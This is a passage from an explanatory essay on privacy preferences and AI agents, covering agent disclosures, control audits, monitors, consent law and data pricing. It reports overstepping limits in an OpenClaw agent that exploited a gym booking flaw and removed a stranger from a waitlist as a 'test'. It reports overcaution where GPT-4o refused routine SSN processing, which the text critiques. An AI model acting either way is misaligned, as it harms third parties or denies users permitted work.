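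Contextual integrity helps to explain why. Sellers routinely tell buyers where to collect things, so the data type, the subject and the recipient were all normal. Robb cared about the transmission principle, which was that the address should be sent only after he had agreed to the sale. An agent that had learned the general norm might well have sent the address too, and a benchmark built on that norm might not have counted this as a leak.

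The ask-or-act rule would have done better, provided the agent treated "always allow" as evidence of what Robb wanted, not a final answer. Suppose 90% of the people who click it would be happy for the agent to send their address to a buyer they have never heard of. With the earlier figures (10 for a wrong disclosure, 0.2 for a question), sending the address without asking has an average loss of 1, compared with 0.2 for asking. Wrongly disclosing a home address probably deserves a figure higher than 10, which strengthens the case for asking.

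### The gym waiting list

In August, Australian media reported on a man called Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products. He was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on a model of the user's choice, in his case Anthropic's Claude. He asked the agent to get him into a popular morning class at his gym. It found a flaw in the booking software and used it to book him much further ahead than the gym allowed.

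Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the software didn't check who was cancelling whose reservation. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message from the original report: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1." The test had removed that person from the list. Andrew told the agent to undo it, but it couldn't. He then had it write to the software company about the flaw.

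Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment (Engadget, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). The software company said it did not discuss specific security matters (NDTV, *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*). The Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of an agent doing what its user asked in a way he had not explicitly approved.

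| What the agent did | Did the user permit it? | Did he ask for it? | Did he want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse sent the home address | Yes, through "always allow" | In effect, through the reply template | Only after he had approved the sale |
| Muse offered another item for $100 below the minimum | Unclear | No, he had set the minimum | No |
| The OpenClaw agent removed a gym-goer | Not explicitly, though the software let it | He asked whether he could move up | No, he asked the agent to undo it |

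Engadget's writer wonders what Andrew could have done differently, since nobody thinks to add "without hacking anything" when asking for a gym class. A better model of Andrew's preferences would have helped, because he didn't want the stranger removed. But, as with Marta's friend, matching the user's preferences doesn't protect other people. The booking software should have protected the stranger by enforcing a rule that applies whatever the user wants.

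### How often agents do this

Neither case shows how common such failures are. According to Bot Mutiny, people had downloaded Muse three million times by the time of the Guardian's report. Suppose 1% of those downloads led to a sale, or 30,000 sales in total. If Muse sent an address the user didn't want sent in one sale out of 100, there would be 300 such cases, and one would become known if the press heard about one in 300. One would also become known if Muse did so only once in 30,000 sales, a rate 300 times lower, and the press heard about every case.

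The press probably hears about few of these incidents. Robb reviews technology for an audience and Andrew works in the industry, so both recognised what had happened and could get attention for it. The person who lost the place at the gym may not know why. Many users won't notice an unwanted disclosure, given how many people in the surveys missed leaks in drafts they had in front of them.

Reports of the same incident can also conflict. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* says the agent got Andrew first place on the list, but the agent wrote in its own message that he had moved from fourth to third.

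Usage data can supply the missing total, but so far it mostly shows what people delegate. The Indian Express describes a study of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The researchers examined hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions from July to October 2025, and counted an interaction as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application. Of the agentic requests, 55% were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Typical requests were editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings.

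These are real choices, so they avoid the main weakness of surveys about hypothetical tasks. But Comet was new and its users were early adopters. A record of the tasks they gave the agent also can't show which tasks they chose to do themselves, or whether they were content with everything the agent did while carrying out a task. A user who had the agent manage an account may never have checked which boxes it ticked.

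### Which preferences a user can set

Robb had a setting for whether Muse could act on Marketplace. He seems not to have had, or not to have found, one for the point at which it could give out his address. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, set out which privacy preferences people should be able to enforce against an agent, and then checked what products offer. They sort the preferences into five categories:

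- **Presence:** whether an agent may be added to the user's software at all, and whether it may run in the background.
- **Collection:** what it may record, including things users don't know they are producing, such as text they delete before sending.
- **Further use:** whether anyone may use the data for advertising, inferences about the user or model training, pass it on, or have employees read it.
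- **Persistence:** whether the agent may stay, start new activity or extend its reach once the task is over.
- **Autonomy:** which decisions it may take alone and which it must bring to the user.

By default, an agent would collect and share only what the user's task requires. Users could sort decisions into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is or whether the action can be undone. When a decision needs the user's input and the user is unavailable, the agent would wait or decline.

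In October 2026, the researchers reviewed the public documentation of 30 assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. Muse and OpenClaw were not among them. The denominators in the table vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

| What the user can do | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites and files the agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
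| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Refuse the use of their data for model training | 18 of 29 |
| Control which connected services and third parties receive data | 18 of 30 |
| Refuse the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Revoke the agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Filter or mask sensitive data | 7 of 30 |
| Refuse review by the company's staff or contractors | 6 of 30 |

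Most of the products let users decide what an agent can access and whether it must ask permission first. Far fewer let users stop the company's staff from accessing their data. Users may also struggle to tell which settings are in effect, because companies document the default for only 40% of them. The audit recorded what companies say they offer and did not test whether the controls work. The researchers also viewed the documentation from the United States, so they may have missed controls that companies offer elsewhere.

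None of the 32 types of control they found would let Idris say "give restaurants my email address but not my phone number". He could block the agent's access to his contacts, mask sensitive data in the few products that allow it, or make the agent ask about everything. His rule combines a kind of data, a recipient and a purpose, as nearly every example in contextual integrity does. He can still write the rule in an instruction, but then he depends on the model to follow it.

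Approval settings come closest, and companies are starting to automate them. Kochar and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions instead of the user. This interrupts the user less often, but the classifier, like the automated predictors of permission decisions, can be wrong about what a particular user would allow.

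The researchers built eight small demonstrations to test whether stricter controls are feasible. In one, a user asks an agent to book a weekend trip, which involves buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details to the airline. The booking platform also turns on fare tracking and signs the user up for a newsletter. Under the platform's defaults, four of the six actions go ahead without approval. Under the user's preferences, the agent has to ask before doing anything the user hasn't explicitly allowed.

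For actions like these, Kochar and colleagues recommend a separate program, outside the model, that compares the final request with a record of what the user approved and blocks the request if the two differ. If Robb had approved "reply to buyers", the program might still have let his address through. Muse would have had to ask him before recording an approval as specific as "send the address to this buyer", and Usman would have had to wait for an answer.

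In several of the demonstrations, the user gets the same answer whether the controls are on or off. The researchers conclude that such controls often make the agent only slightly less useful. But they chose the tasks themselves, no real users took part, and most of the blocked uses of data, such as logging a search for a trip to Japan, weren't needed for the task. Cases where the agent would do a better job with the data are harder. The researchers also acknowledge that more controls could exhaust people, as cookie banners have.

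### Checking an agent against its user's preferences

A user can also have another program watch the agent. Yidan Hu and Ye Zheng of the Rochester Institute of Technology developed AudAgent, which monitors what an agent collects, processes and shares. According to RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, AudAgent compares each action with either the company's published privacy policy or preferences the user has set, and flags risky actions.

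The second comparison matters more for Idris, because an agent can follow its maker's policy exactly and still give out his number. Policies are also poor standards because, according to the researchers, terms such as "personal information" are too vague to check anything against.

They also tested how agents handle US Social Security numbers. Agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models did not refuse to process the numbers through third-party tools, while agents running on GPT-4o consistently refused. The university presents refusal as the safer behaviour, but an agent that refuses fails a user who wants it to file a tax return. The test shows which models apply a blanket rule, but provides little evidence about which ones would do what a given user wants.

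AudAgent can only check an agent against preferences the user has thought to state. If Robb had copied his Muse settings into it, it would probably have flagged nothing, because they were set to "always allow". An instruction such as "ask me before giving anyone my address" might have helped, but he wrote one like that only after the buyer had gone home.

### Opt-out signals in California and the EU

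Browsers can already state one privacy preference for their users automatically. Global Privacy Control is a short signal that a browser attaches to every request, telling the website not to sell or share the user's data. In California, the law gives people the right to opt out this way and will require every browser to include the signal from 2027, according to Kochar and colleagues. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have all brought enforcement actions, and websites' compliance is improving slowly. Two earlier schemes, P3P and Do Not Track, failed because nothing obliged websites to respect them. (Sebastian Zimmeck, one of the paper's lead researchers, is also an editor of the signal's specification.)

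In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from the opposite default. A company needs a lawful basis before it processes personal data, and the most common one is opt-in consent. Kochar and colleagues say Global Privacy Control can work under EU law too, and another signal, Advanced Data Protection Control, was designed for it. But where the law requires people to opt in, a signal can only confirm a refusal, and its absence doesn't mean the user has agreed.

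Agents make these signals harder to pass on. With a browser, every request goes through one point, but an agent booking a trip may give the user's name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's. The main protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers had to put the signal in a general-purpose field. In one demonstration, the publishers that respected the signal stopped logging the agent's visits, but the model provider's log hardly changed.

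Participants in a privacy workshop in Dublin, whose proposals OpenAI (2026) published without endorsing them, wanted the agent to enforce its user's choices. If an agent withholds a phone number from a restaurant, the user doesn't have to rely on the restaurant to respect that choice, as they would once the number had been sent. A privacy signal would express only one very general preference, even if everyone respected it, so an agent couldn't use it to decide whether to fill in a particular box on a booking form.

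### Whether an agent can consent for its user

If Idris's agent clicks "I agree" on a restaurant's terms, American contract law may well bind him to them. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, cite two statutes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract doesn't fail merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person. Pasquale and Carter warn that the contract might therefore still be binding if the agent made a mistake. Idris would then have to seek compensation from the developer, under law that is still unsettled.

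IBTimes UK reports that the Australian criminal offences that might cover the gym case require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew apparently didn't know, and nobody has reported any charges.

A binding contract also doesn't show that the user gave informed consent. Kochar and colleagues want companies to prove that a person understood the important terms, which an agent's click doesn't do. They say that an agent should have no authority to express preferences on its user's behalf. The GDPR, as adopted in 2016, defines consent as a specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes. A user could argue that clicking "always allow" at set-up met none of these conditions.

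Whether an agent's acceptance counts as the user's consent could reasonably depend on how much the user decided in advance. If Idris tells his agent to accept any terms that forbid passing on his number, and the agent reads the terms correctly, its acceptance is close to being his own. If it accepts because people like him usually do, it is predicting what he would choose, and he hasn't consented even if the prediction is right.

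Pasquale and Carter are more hopeful about agents that refuse privacy terms. They respond to the legal scholars Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who argue that courts should stop enforcing most of the privacy terms nobody reads. Companies would then have to present short, clear terms, but Pasquale and Carter expect people still wouldn't read them. An agent could briefly interview its user about privacy and then automatically turn down objectionable terms. For this to work, the law might have to stop companies from cutting off customers who decline new terms.

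Refusing is the safer task for an imperfect agent, because a refusal is easier to undo than a disclosure. The interview is a weaker part of the plan, because people's own statements about privacy improved predictions only a little in the phone study. Reading the terms is also hard. CLAUDETTE, a 2019 project that Pasquale and Carter cite, missed 20% of potentially unfair clauses.

### Biased agents and unequal bargains

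Pasquale and Carter worry more about who will supply these agents. A consumer organisation might build a loyal one, but companies whose business depends on data could build their own, promote them heavily and push them up the app store rankings. Such an agent could play down the risks of bad terms, or collect data on the pretext of needing it to explain the terms. Pasquale and Carter compare this to search engines, which once clearly separated paid results from the rest but gradually stopped doing so. They suggest licensing the agents, treating them as fiduciaries (bound to act in the user's interest, like the duty of loyalty proposed for shopping agents) or having governments provide them. They also mention a European proposal to make agents disclose conflicts of interest, but doubt that people would read the disclosures.

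Their other problem would remain even if every agent were loyal and matched its user perfectly. Suppose a bank offers a million customers $5 each to let its app track what they do in other apps, and each customer's data is worth $40 to the bank once it has everybody's. Marta thinks her data is worth almost nothing, so she would take the $5, and an agent that matched her preferences would take it for her. If every customer accepts, the bank pays $5 million for data worth $40 million. No customer can get a better price by refusing, because the bank hardly needs any one person's data.

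Pasquale and Carter propose, as a starting point, that companies pay people at least 66% of the expected value of their data, or royalties at the same rate. In this example, each customer would get $26.40. They expect companies to hire valuation experts to argue that the data is worth less. A valuation of $7.50 would bring the payment back to about $5.
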